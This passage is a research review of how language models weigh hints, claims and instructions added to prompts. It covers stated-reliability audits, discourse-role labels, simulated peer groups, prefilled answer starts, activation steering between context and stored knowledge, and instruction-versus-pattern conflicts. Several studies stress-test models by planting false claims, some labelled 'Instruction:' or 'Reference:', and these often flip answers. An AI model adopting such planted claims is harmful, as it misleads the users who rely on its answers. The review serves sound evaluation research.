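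Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, used the same logic to study words flashed briefly on a screen. After each word, participants had to complete the beginning of a word, such as "ela" for "elastic". The inclusion instructions allowed them to use the flashed word. The exclusion instructions told them to use a different word if they had seen the flashed one, and otherwise to use the first word that came to mind.

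Let C be the probability that a participant consciously perceives the flashed word. Let U be the probability that the word comes to mind without conscious perception, through unconscious influence or by chance. The probabilities of completing the stem with the flashed word are then:

inclusion = C + U(1 − C)

exclusion = U(1 − C)

C is the inclusion rate minus the exclusion rate, and U is the exclusion rate divided by 1 − C. If participants produced the flashed word 60% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, C would be 0.30 and U would be 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

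The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the chance of a word coming to mind unconsciously is the same whether or not the participant also perceives it consciously. It also assumes that C and U stay the same across the two tests. Debner and Jacoby acknowledge that the method can look circular, since researchers use equations that assume independence to produce estimates, then cite those estimates as evidence of independence. They respond by changing something that, on grounds unrelated to the equations, should affect only one process. In three of their four experiments, dividing participants' attention lowered C and left U unchanged.

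Jacoby's group found the same pattern in memory. Balota cites a review of 20 studies in which manipulations such as divided attention changed recollection estimates by 0.24 on average but familiarity estimates by only 0.002. Payne (2008) describes in *What Mistakes Disclose* how the procedure spread to social psychology.

### Objections to independence

Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, challenged the method's central assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. According to Balota, they found consistent correlations between the estimates of the two. Jacoby and Shrout replied that these correlations appear only when researchers average over items for each participant, or over participants for each item. They argued that the method's equations apply to single trials.

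Curran and Hintzman also found that longer study raised the recollection estimate but lowered the familiarity estimate, although studying a word for longer should hardly make it less familiar. Jacoby suspected that Curran and Hintzman's instructions had led participants to think of a completion and then check whether they recognised it. Recollection would then act on a word that an automatic process had already supplied, so the two processes would not be independent. He reproduced the result with the original instructions, but when he used instructions that discouraged the check, his results were consistent with independence.

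Other experiments have challenged the idea that familiarity is automatic. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that the familiarity estimates changed when the tests had a different mix of old words and when people took them with divided attention.

Independence is also only one possible relation between two processes. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* lists two others that researchers have assumed: exclusivity, where a judgement rests on one process or the other but never both, and redundancy, where every recollected item is also familiar. A strict form of exclusivity, where a model copies hints only when it would otherwise be wrong, is easy to test. If it held, false hints would not lower accuracy, but they lowered Llama 70B's from a baseline of 0.82 to 0.58.

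### The procedure applied to hints

A true hint favours the same option as the model's knowledge, as in an inclusion test, while a false hint conflicts with that knowledge, as in an exclusion test. Copying replaces C in the equations, and baseline accuracy replaces U. The psychological labels don't carry over, so the equations don't show whether copying is conscious.

The closest precedent is a version that Lindsay and Jacoby developed for the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. The word may match the ink ("red" in red) or conflict with it ("red" in blue), just as a hint may match or conflict with the model's existing knowledge. Lindsay and Jacoby estimated separate contributions from reading the word and naming the colour. Balota reports one experiment in which they varied how often the word and ink conflicted. The word-reading estimate was 0.56 when most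 trials matched and 0.30 when most conflicted, while the colour-naming estimate hardly changed (0.84 and 0.88).

The independence assumption fails badly for both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. For Llama 70B on MMLU, T − F gives a g of 0.41. Dividing F by 1 − g (0.58/0.59) then gives a baseline accuracy of 0.98, but the actual baseline was 0.82. For Llama 8B, the same equations give a baseline of about 1.00, but the actual baseline was 0.68.

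Jacoby had no test this direct, because a psychologist can't switch off a participant's conscious perception to measure U alone. An experimenter working with a language model can do so by deleting the hint. This baseline adds a third measurement for two unknowns, so the results can contradict the equations.

The 0.98 is the model's accuracy on the 59% of questions where it didn't follow the hint, which were mostly questions it could answer correctly. If copying had been unrelated to knowledge, Llama 70B would have scored 0.59 × 0.82, or 0.48, with a false hint, but it scored 0.58. The extra ten points come from resisting false hints more often when its own answer was right. We would expect this whether the model weighs the hint against what it knows or copies the hint when unsure.

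Without a baseline, the procedure would give misleading results on harder questions. Moving from MMLU to GPQA should mainly reduce how much Llama 70B knows, and its baseline does fall from 0.82 to 0.42. Yet the equations still give a high estimate of a on GPQA, between 0.83 and 1.00 allowing for rounding, while g rises from 0.41 to 0.97. A researcher with only the two hint conditions could conclude that the model knew nearly all the GPQA answers and had only become more inclined to copy.

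Jacoby and Shrout's reply about averaging doesn't solve the problem with these estimates. Even if copying and knowledge were independent on each question, the averages would still show a mismatch if the model copied more often on hard questions. To test for independence within a question, an experimenter would have to read the option probabilities or run the same question many times under each condition.

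The equations distinguish weighing from random copying when applied to the single question that starts at 0.95. Weighing gives a true-hint probability of 0.995 and a false-hint probability of 0.805, from which the equations estimate a baseline of 0.99 instead of the actual 0.95. If the model copies the hint in a random share of runs, the estimate is exactly 0.95. The estimate is also 0.95 if the model ignores the hint on this question, but then the estimate of g is zero. No one seems to have published an application of Jacoby's procedure to a language model, either question by question or on average.

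## Experiments that vary the added claim

A model that weighs a hint and a model that copies it only when unsure can get the same scores with true and false hints. To tell these apart, some experimenters keep the option named in the hint fixed and vary how strongly the added text supports it.

### Claims about experts and majorities

Ravikiran and Vohra took this approach in an audit published in September 2026. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on 5,000 questions. A thousand English questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The rest came from a related test set in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model answered every question under 11 conditions, for a total of 220,000 outputs.

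One condition was the baseline and one was filler. Seven were false claims, and for each question the researchers drew one wrong option at random and used it in all seven. Four of these claims said that most people, a subject expert, another AI assistant or a student had picked the option. The other three credited it to a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The last two conditions were true claims, which said that a majority or an expert had picked the right option. Using the same wrong option in every false claim matters because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If the expert had named a plausible option and the majority an absurd one, differences between the options would have affected the comparison of the sources.

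Their main metric is the adoption rate among questions right at baseline, or the switching rate for short:

switching rate = (right at baseline, named wrong option with the claim) / (right at baseline, any valid answer with the claim)

The results below pool the four models and five languages.

| Added sentence | Accuracy | Chose the named option | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | – | – |
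| Filler | 49.9% | – | – |
| False majority claim | 44.6% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| False expert claim | 30.0% | 52.4% | 41.1% |
| True majority claim | 73.8% | 73.8% | – |
| True expert claim | 84.9% | 84.9% | – |

The baseline row counts responses without a usable letter as wrong, while the other rows exclude them. Excluding them from the baseline too would raise its accuracy to about 51.7%, so the filler sentence seems to have lowered accuracy by around two points. Filler is therefore the fairer comparison for the claims. The false expert claim reduced accuracy by 40% relative to filler, which is close to the switching rate of 41.1%. Most of the answers that became wrong therefore probably switched to the option attributed to the expert, as expected if the models were responding to the claim rather than merely being disturbed by it.

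The majority claims show why a false claim needs a true counterpart. The false majority claim turned only 12.5% of right answers wrong, and on its own this result might suggest that the models mostly ignored what other people had chosen. But if we assume that a true claim never turns a right answer wrong, the true majority claim corrected about 48% of the errors, and the true expert claim about 70%. The models must have used the majority claim on many questions, although these were questions they had got wrong without it. The true claims have the same ceiling as Samsami and colleagues' true hint.

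### Stated reliability

The three reliability claims get around this ceiling. Here are the switching rates for each model, with the four source claims for comparison.

| Source of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| A student | 5.4% | 14.5% | 7.4% | 34.7% |
| A majority | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
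| An expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Correct 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| Correct 50% of the time | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| Correct 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

Gemma switched from a right answer to the option named by the source in 1.3% of cases with the 20% source and 58.6% with the 90% source. The two added sentences name the same option in the same place and differ only in that percentage, so the rates would have been equal if Gemma were simply copying the letter.

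On at least 57% of the questions Gemma had answered correctly, it avoided the named option when the source was poor and chose it when the source was good. Gemma can't have ignored the added line on those questions, because changing the number in the line changed the answer. A single true hint could not have shown this, because it would have named the option Gemma already preferred.

We can also calculate how much each claim should count. Suppose a question has ten options and a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. A source that is correct 20% of the time names a given option 20% of the time when that option is right and 8.9% of the time when another option is right. Its claim should therefore multiply the odds of the named option against any other by 0.20/0.089, or 2.25. The factor is 9 for the 50% source and 81 for the 90% source. Suppose a model initially assigns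 its own answer 20 times the probability of the named option. If it weighed claims this way, it would keep its answer after a claim from the 20% or 50% source but switch after one from the 90% source. One of Claude's printed examples fits this pattern. Claude correctly answered a question about the future of weapons of mass destruction, kept its answer when a 20% source named option B, and switched to B when the source was 90% reliable.

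A flat response is much harder to interpret. Qwen switched away from 26% to 28% of its right answers, whatever the stated reliability. In those cases, it may have registered the suggested letter and ignored the reliability. That would fit one example in which Qwen had the right value for a numerical approximation but gave it up for a student's guess and for the answers of all three rated sources. In the other cases, Qwen may have ignored the added sentence, or it may have treated the claim as equally strong each time but given more weight to its own answer. The flat rate can't distinguish between these two explanations. Qwen did treat some sources differently, switching twice as often for experts as for AI assistants.

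GPT-5.4 is also flat, at a lower level, and its three intervals overlap. It could be ignoring claims of this form, or its preferences could be so strong that even a factor of 81 rarely matters. The second explanation seems unlikely for a model that got more than half of the questions wrong. Its accuracy with true claims could help settle this, but the published figures pool all four models. The pooled accuracy of 84.9% doesn't show that GPT-5.4 improved, because the average would have been 86.5% if GPT-5.4 had stayed at its baseline of 46.0% and the other three had reached 100%. Its 17.0% switching rate for experts is better evidence that it sometimes uses such sentences. When asked to translate "Leo is taller than Cathy" into logical notation, it kept the right answer when another AI assistant had supposedly reversed the two names, but reversed them itself when an expert had supposedly done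 so.

### Limits of the audit

Ravikiran and Vohra caution that the low rates for students may come from the verb, since the student "guessed" while the other sources "chose". They tested only one sentence per source, and a different wording for the expert might have given a different rate. They turned extended reasoning off where the model offered it and asked for a single letter, so the results don't describe models that work through a question first. They ran each prompt once and did not report how often the filler sentence alone changed a correct answer to the option named in the false claims. Without that baseline, rates of 1% or 2% can't be distinguished from chance changes, and even GPT-5.4's 7% is uncertain.

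The pooled rates depend heavily on the four Indian languages, where baseline accuracy was 48%, compared with 62% in English. Averaged over the four source claims, Claude's switching rate was 3.8% in English and 24.0% in Tamil. The questions are not translations of each other, so difficulty may explain much of the gap. In English, models switched on 6.6% of the questions that the other three models had all answered correctly, and on 27.8% of those that none of the other three had. We would expect more switching on harder questions whether models weigh the added claim or copy it when unsure.

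The published 95% intervals are also too wide for the stated number of questions, and the mismatch is unexplained. For Gemma and the expert claim, the interval runs from 60.4% to 71.1%. Gemma answered 59.4% of the 5,000 questions correctly at baseline, and a sample of nearly 3,000 should give an interval of less than two points either way. The published interval would fit a sample of about 300, and the intervals for the other models are too wide by a similar factor. Either the intervals are wrong or the switching rates are based on roughly a tenth of the stated questions. Gemma's rise from 1.3% to 58.6% is far too large for this to matter, but the small differences between weak sources are less certain than one would expect from 220,000 outputs.

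### Confidence and reliability together

Gemma's rise has one possible explanation other than the model weighing the claim against its own answer. The stated number could make a model copy good sources more often without making this comparison. To rule this out, an experimenter has to measure how strongly the model favoured its own answer before it saw the claim.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with questions about the latitude of cities. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, an earlier and smaller relative of the Gemma in the audit. It first chose between two latitudes, for example 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same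 answer, the opposite answer or an answer shown only as "xx". The researchers invented this other model. In half of the conditions, they also hid Gemma's own first answer.

The condition with both answers hidden is a negative control. The prompt still mentions an adviser and its accuracy but gives no information about which option is right. Gemma changed about 12% of its answers in this condition, calculated from the published averages. When the adviser's answer was shown and Gemma's own stayed hidden, Gemma changed 85.0% of its answers if the adviser disagreed and almost none if the adviser agreed. So the direction of the advice mattered, and the presence of an adviser alone can't explain the changes.

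When Gemma received opposing advice, it nearly always changed answers if its initial confidence was below a certain threshold, and mostly kept the rest. The threshold varied with the adviser's stated accuracy. The last row shows the threshold for an ideal reasoner, which should give up an answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | 50% | 60% | 70% |
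|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at which Gemma changed half its answers | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ideal threshold | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Gemma weighed the advice, in the sense that its decision depended on both its own confidence and the adviser's accuracy. With a pure gate, it would have changed its answer at the same rate at every level of confidence. If it had copied the advice only when unsure, the confidence threshold for changing its answer would have been the same whatever the adviser's accuracy.

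However, Gemma gave the advice too much weight. On a two-option question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should change nothing. Yet Gemma gave up most answers in which it had less than 0.77 confidence, a shift of about 1.2 in log-odds. This shift may well come from copying or from a general readiness to back down when contradicted. Raising the stated accuracy to 70% increased the shift to about 3.2, an extra 2.0 where an ideal reasoner would have added 0.85. Because the recommended letter stayed the same, only this increase is evidence that Gemma used the stated accuracy.

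Kumaran and colleagues also report that opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. They conclude that the model gives contradiction too much weight. The ceiling on confidence may again explain part of this asymmetry. If a model starts at 0.90 and an adviser with 80% accuracy agrees, the ideal confidence is 0.973, and even a jump to certainty would be only 1.4 times the proper update. If the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence can overshoot by much more.

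Showing Gemma its own first answer made a large difference. It then changed 39.2% of its answers under opposing advice and none without advice. The displayed answer is itself added information that favours one option. In tests where a model answers, receives an objection and answers again in the same conversation, it may therefore keep its answer because of the earlier text and not because of what it learned in training. To check whether Gemma was simply repeating that text, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its earlier answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of these trials, but in only 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own, so it was still processing the question.

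Another model in the study, DeepSeek 7B, was truly insensitive to the advice. It did about as well as the others on the latitude questions but did not follow the adviser. If the researchers had counted only how often it kept its answer against opposing advice, this insensitivity might have looked like admirable firmness.

### Claims that differ in plausibility

An experimenter can also keep the source fixed and vary how far its claim departs from what the model has learned. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) did this with six models, including GPT-4o, that are now out of date. It used more than 1,200 questions on topics such as drug doses and Olympic records, each paired with a document that contained the answer, and altered the documents to introduce errors ranging from subtle to blatant. The models replaced their own correct answers with the document's false ones more than 60% of the time.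 They did so less often when the false value was further from the truth, and more often when they had given their first answer a low probability.

If a model accepts a slightly wrong dose but rejects a wildly wrong one in the same kind of document, it isn't ignoring documents. The two cases differ in how well the claim fits the model's learned knowledge, so that knowledge must have affected the outcome. Varying the claim therefore complements varying stated reliability, which changes the strength of the claim but not its fit with that knowledge.

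### The same claim under different labels

Reliability and plausibility are reasons to believe or doubt a claim, while a label such as "Reference:" or "Example:" tells the reader what the text is for. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, put a false statement before each of 500 MMLU-Pro questions and changed only the label in front of it. The statement had the form "The answer is (B)", followed by the text of that option, and each question kept the same wrong option under every label.

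| Adoption rate | Accuracy without the claim | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

With GPT-5.5, the rate was 80.2% under "Reference:" and 71.6% under "Evidence:". On 421 of the 500 questions, the model adopted the false answer when the statement was labelled "Instruction:" but not when the same statement, in the same place, was labelled "Example:". The reverse never happened. As with Gemma and the reliability claims, this shows that the model's resistance did not come from failing to register such lines.

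Kawada and Kellis had found something similar when they attributed a number to an unrelated problem. An example usually illustrates a different case, so a model may be right to disregard its answer. Zhu and colleagues' test of nested labels supports this. When they placed the "Reference:" statement inside an "Example:", GPT-5.5's adoption rate was 28.2%, compared with 82.6% for the reference alone in the same run. If the word "Reference" had simply triggered copying, the outer label should have made little difference.

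The evidence that the other labels work through their meaning is weaker. With Llama 3 8B, the nonsense label "Zorple:", included as a negative control, produced an adoption rate of 88.4%, higher than "Instruction:". For that model, an unfamiliar word and a colon were enough to raise adoption above the unlabelled rate.

GPT-5.5 resists the "Example:" version but doesn't entirely ignore it. The model got 14.6% of the questions wrong without the claim. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would pick the false option used in the claim only about 1.6% of the time, well below the 11.4% observed with "Example:". For Qwen2.5, the false option's log-probability just before the answer was 9.1 higher than the right option's under "Reference:" and 5.7 lower under "Example:". Without the same measurement for the question alone, we can't tell whether the example pushed the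 model a little towards the false option or had no effect.

When the researchers removed the option letters and asked for a short phrase, GPT-5.5's adoption of the unlabelled claim fell from 72.4% to 15.2%. With the label "Reference:", adoption hardly changed, at 76.0%. Much of the adoption of the unlabelled claim therefore seems to depend on having a letter to copy, while the effect of "Reference:" does not seem to. Embedding the claim in a short passage narrowed the differences between labels, with adoption at 39.4% for "Reference:" and 23.2% for "Example:".

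On a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted the result of a misleading "previous solution". The researchers take this as a sign that models resist misleading solutions when they have to derive the answer themselves. That may be true, but a positive control would have been most useful here, because all the added solutions were false and a model that checked them would score the same zero as a model that skipped them.

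These results also suggest that GPT-5.4's apparent stability in the audit may depend on how the claim was worded. When a sentence said that an expert had chosen an option, GPT-5.4 switched to that option on 17.0% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly. When the prompt simply stated an answer, GPT-5.5 adopted it on 72.4% of all questions. The two studies differ in model, language, metric and position of the claim, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a low rate under one wording is poor evidence that a model resists false claims in general.

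### Peers who are right or wrong

A low adoption rate can mean that a claim had little effect, that the model's own preference outweighed it, or that the claim pushed the model in the opposite direction. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested the last possibility with simulated groups. A model saw six other agents answer a question before it gave its own answer. In the "Correct Guidance" condition all six were right, and in "Wrong Guidance" all six gave the same wrong answer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the 3,299 questions cover logic and language.

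| Accuracy | Alone | Six right peers | Six wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 52.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 84.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.1% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.1% | 45.4% | 73.7% |

Qwen2 followed the group almost everywhere, and GPT-4o did so in part. Llama 3.1 70B did worse when its peers were right and better when they were wrong. Weng and colleagues describe the Llama 3.1 models as markedly resistant to outside guidance, because the 70B model lost only 9.2% of its right answers when its peers were wrong. The results with right peers contradict that description. By their figures, the model corrected 12.0% of its errors in that condition, so it must have lost about 36% of its right answers while six peers were giving those same answers.

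The pattern is clearest on a task with two possible answers, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.7% alone, 8.3% when its peers gave the right answer and 96.7% when they gave the wrong one, because it was choosing the option they had rejected. The model used the added information on most questions but followed it on very few, and it would have appeared highly robust in a test with only false claims.

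Averages can hide such effects. On average, peers seem to hardly affect the 405B model. But on a task about who is lying, its score rose from 53.2% to 71.4% when its peers were right and fell to 32.3% when they were wrong. On the task about steps, right peers lowered its score from 78.3% to 56.0%. These opposite effects largely cancel in the average. An average over many tasks that barely changes is therefore even weaker evidence that a model ignores added information than a response that doesn't vary with stated reliability.

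The same study also varied the peers' reliability by giving them a track record. In the "Doubt" condition, the six peers gave wrong answers in five earlier rounds and the right answer in the last. GPT-4o then scored 58.7%, compared with 84.9% when the same right answers came without a history. GPT-4o was not told that the earlier answers were wrong, so it may have judged them itself and trusted the group less. But distrust alone should only have lowered its score to the baseline of 72.3%. The additional drop could come from avoiding the group's answer, as with Llama, or from the longer prompt. A history of answers from unrelated agents would have helped to separate these two explanations.

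### Crossed cues

A model usually gives the right option a higher probability than a wrong one before any claim is added to the prompt, so a true claim needs to raise its option's probability by less for the model to choose it. If a model adopts true claims more often than false ones, it may be favouring options that were already more probable.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues designed a control for this problem in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026). They write the first token of an answer into the model's response, rather than adding a claim to the prompt, and let the model continue from there. The token may be a single letter or a longer piece of a word. If the question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, "P" would correctly start "Paris", while "L" would be an incorrect start that could lead to "London".

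In the simpler controls, which were run first, the correct first token raised accuracy in all 16 open models, while a random token lowered it by 22.7 points on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one point. These two negative controls gave very different results. A random token carries no information about the answer, but it isn't neutral, because the model still has to continue from a bad beginning.

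The crossed design pairs two questions that ask for the same type of answer, such as a place. Each question receives the first token of its own correct answer in one run and the first token of the other question's answer in another. Each token is therefore correct for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels any effect of the token itself. The researchers also matched the pairs so that the model had given the two first tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7, and used only questions whose correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates.

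| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed after the correct start | 74% | 60% | 83% | 80% |
| Answer changed after the incorrect start | 78% | 63% | 89% | 83% |
| More confident after the correct start | 66.7% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 60.0% |

The models changed their answers as often after incorrect starts as after correct ones. But in 60% to 67% of the questions (chance would give 50%), the model continued more confidently from the correct start, spreading its probability over fewer possible next tokens. Since the two starts were matched for answer type and prior probability, the models must have had some further knowledge that fitted the correct start better. In Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the more confident of the two continuations raised exact-match accuracy from 15.3% to 25.3%, about two thirds of the gain from supplying the correct start.

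A hint experiment could use this design. The experimenter would find one question on which the model gives the right option a probability of 0.1 and another on which it gives a wrong option the same probability, then add an identically worded hint for that option to each. If the model adopted the two hints equally often, its tendency to adopt true hints more often would come entirely from its prior preferences. The final probabilities might still differ, as the confidence scores did in the original experiment.

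The results of Sok and colleagues don't carry over directly to hints, because a model can reject a claim in its prompt more easily than the beginning of its own answer. The preference for correct starts is also modest, and it falls to about chance when the incorrect start was far more probable beforehand. The researchers tried 36 possible first characters with Llama 3.1 8B on questions where the model's own first character was wrong. The model continued more confidently from the correct character than from the typical alternative in 82.7% of cases, but more confidently than from its own wrong character in only 39.9%.

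## Experiments that vary the instruction about the added text

An experimenter can also keep the claim and the question the same and change only whether the instruction tells the model to use the added text, disregard it, or avoid what it says. A model that gives the text's answer when told to use the text, and its own answer when told to disregard it, can both read the text and ignore it.

It is better to count a question only if the model answers correctly both when told to use the added text and when told to disregard it. If the two tests are scored separately, a model that never reads added text will pass every "disregard" test, and a model that copies whatever it finds in the prompt will pass every "use" test. With joint scoring, a deterministic model whose answers don't depend on the instruction gives the same answer twice and scores zero. If such a model instead chose the text's answer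 at random with probability *p* each time, it would get both right on p(1 − p) of the questions, which is at most a quarter.

### Where is Paris?

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, November 2024) used this scoring. The models it tested are now outdated, but its design is the clearest example of a paired test. The prompt contains a false context, such as "Paris is in England", and the question "Where is Paris?" The right answer is England if the instruction is to answer from the context, and France if it is to ignore the context. Most of the contexts were paragraphs written by a language model to support a false fact, covering 23 kinds of relation, such as capitals and product makers.

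The context came first, then the instruction, then the question. In models of this type, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the internal state at the words "Paris is in England" is identical under both instructions. Any difference between the model's two answers must come from how it uses the context after encoding it.

After fine-tuning (further training) on 2,048 examples, Llama 3.1 8B got both answers right for about 90% of new questions of the same kind. With ten solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it scored about 88%. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B scored from 85% to 95%.

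Both the fine-tuned model and the one given solved examples did much worse on an arithmetic task in which the context only implied its answer. The context redefined 5 as 9 and the question asked for (5 + 1)/2, so the right answer was 5 according to the context and 3 by ordinary arithmetic. Minder and colleagues conclude that models are better at using a context when they can copy the answer from it. The "use" half of the pair therefore has the same weakness as a true hint. The full pair is a stronger test, because a model that only copies fails when told to ignore the context.

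Because these models were fine-tuned, their high scores show only that they can learn to switch between sources. A model without that fine-tuning may switch much less reliably. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models gave the context's answer in 94% to 100% of cases when the prompt supplied a single source, at both low and high levels of certainty. If models follow the context by default, telling them to use it changes little, and the score of a model without the fine-tuning depends mainly on whether it can disregard the context when told to.

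### A number that switches the source

Minder and colleagues then looked for the layers that determine which source the model uses. They ran Llama on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the output of some attention layers at the last position from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 reliably flipped the answer in both directions. The context's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seemed to determine which source the model used, and later layers seemed to retrieve the answer.

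Next they searched the internal state after layer 16 for a single direction, which amounts to one number calculated from the whole list. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set this number to 6 when the model should answer from the context and −6 when it should answer from prior knowledge. The fine-tuned Llama then got both answers right on 83% of questions, compared with 95% with the written instruction.

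The two settings were the same for every question, so they can't have contained "England" or "France". The model must have had access to both answers and used one. When it answered "France", it had therefore encoded the context's claim without using it, which could not be determined from the answer alone.

The same direction worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which had never trained on the task. This model got both answers right on 73% of questions when the number was set by hand, far more than with the written instruction. On many questions, it evidently had both answers available but failed to choose between them as instructed. Across versions of the model, the gap between the number's values under the two instructions correlated strongly with the paired score (0.908).

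### Later tests of the switch

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared this direction with one of their own on four models. To calculate theirs, they averaged the internal state over questions with a false passage and over questions without one, then subtracted one average from the other. The results below are for NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages.

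| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer, no steering | 33.7% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 42.2% |
| Stored answer, Minder's direction | 53.5% | 50.8% | 58.6% | 52.1% |
| Stored answer, Lou's direction | 56.8% | 54.6% | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Passage's answer, no steering | 49.4% | 36.7% | 52.6% | 45.8% |
| Passage's answer, Minder's direction | 52.3% | 46.1% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
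| Passage's answer, Lou's direction | 55.5% | 56.0% | 65.4% | 60.2% |

Minder's direction moved the answers the intended way in every case on both question sets, and Lou's always worked better. As a negative control, Lou and colleagues used directions from random splits, which changed the rates by at most 1.5 points. These results support the idea of a switch, but the effects are much smaller than one might expect from the 83% figure.

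This study reports the two rates separately, so it doesn't show how many individual questions switched answers. With Minder's direction, Llama gave the stored answer to 53.5% of questions at one setting and the passage's answer to 52.3% at the other. The share of questions that switched could be anywhere from 5.8% to 52.3%.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also steers models towards either the context or their stored knowledge without fine-tuning, and describes the two as superposed in the network. This is consistent with Minder and colleagues' claim that a model can hold both at once.

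### An instruction against a pattern

The added text can also be a record of the model's supposed earlier answers. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) had a user tell the model to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted 1 to 50 prefilled turns, in each of which the model appeared to have answered "EU", and asked a new question. They tested 13 models in May 2026 with this and other pairs of instruction and pattern.

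When the answer was a fixed word or phrase, models followed the instruction 27% of the time on average, compared with 43% for tasks such as translating or writing code. The fixed-answer rates ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 49% and GPT-5.2 without reasoning at 10%.

Further tests on three models suggest why. When told to sort each question into "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but takes only a one-word answer, the models complied 43% of the time. They complied more often when told to write a few sentences without using the question: 69% of the time when the topic was a random animal and 57% when it was a random geography topic. Producing varied output seems to protect against the pattern more than engaging with the question does. Hint experiments usually ask for a single letter, so they may understate how well a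 model can disregard added text when it answers in sentences.

Camassa and Shiller also swapped the instruction and the pattern. When the instruction was to affirm something that agreed with the model's training, such as "The earth is round", and the pattern contradicted it, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time. With the roles reversed, it did so 6% of the time. Either result alone would have been very misleading about how reliably the model follows instructions. For the same reason, the cue in a paired test of hints should name the model's preferred option in some trials and another option in others.

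In a variant with six models, the user told the model that the earlier answers would be prefilled, that the prefilling would stop at some point, and that the model should then take care to answer "USA".

| Followed the instruction | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
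| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The average gain was 8 points, with a 95% interval from −25 to +41. Camassa and Shiller interpret the results as generally supporting the idea that the warning helps, and they attribute Llama's drop to noise because they ran only 15 trials for each conversation length. But a model that almost always follows an instruction would rarely fail half of 15 trials by chance. The warning names the rival answer and presents it as the user's deliberate choice, which may have strengthened the pattern for Llama.

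The cause of the gains is also unclear, because the warning both repeats the instruction and explains the prefilling. A control that repeats the instruction without explaining the prefilling would show how much each part contributes.

Reasoning raised the rate at which Hermes 4 70B followed fixed-answer instructions from 2% to 68%. The remaining failures varied. In one printed example, the user asked for Russian translations after earlier turns in French, and Hermes reasoned that the user had probably made a mistake and meant French. In another, it restated the instruction correctly and concluded that it should answer "USA", but then answered "EU".

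### Disobedience as a charitable reading

People also reinterpret instructions that make little sense to them. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave misleading instructions to people and to four models that are now long out of date. One instruction was to judge whether a passage and a statement contain many similar words. The passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the statement is that a female rabbit is called a buck. The correct answer is yes, but readers are likely to judge whether the statement follows from the passage instead, and so answer no.

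The two tasks had opposite answers for every misleading item, so a single yes or no showed which task the respondent had done. People mostly did the task in the instruction. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 often judged whether the statement followed from the passage instead. GPT-4 was closer to people, but its results varied a lot between instructions.

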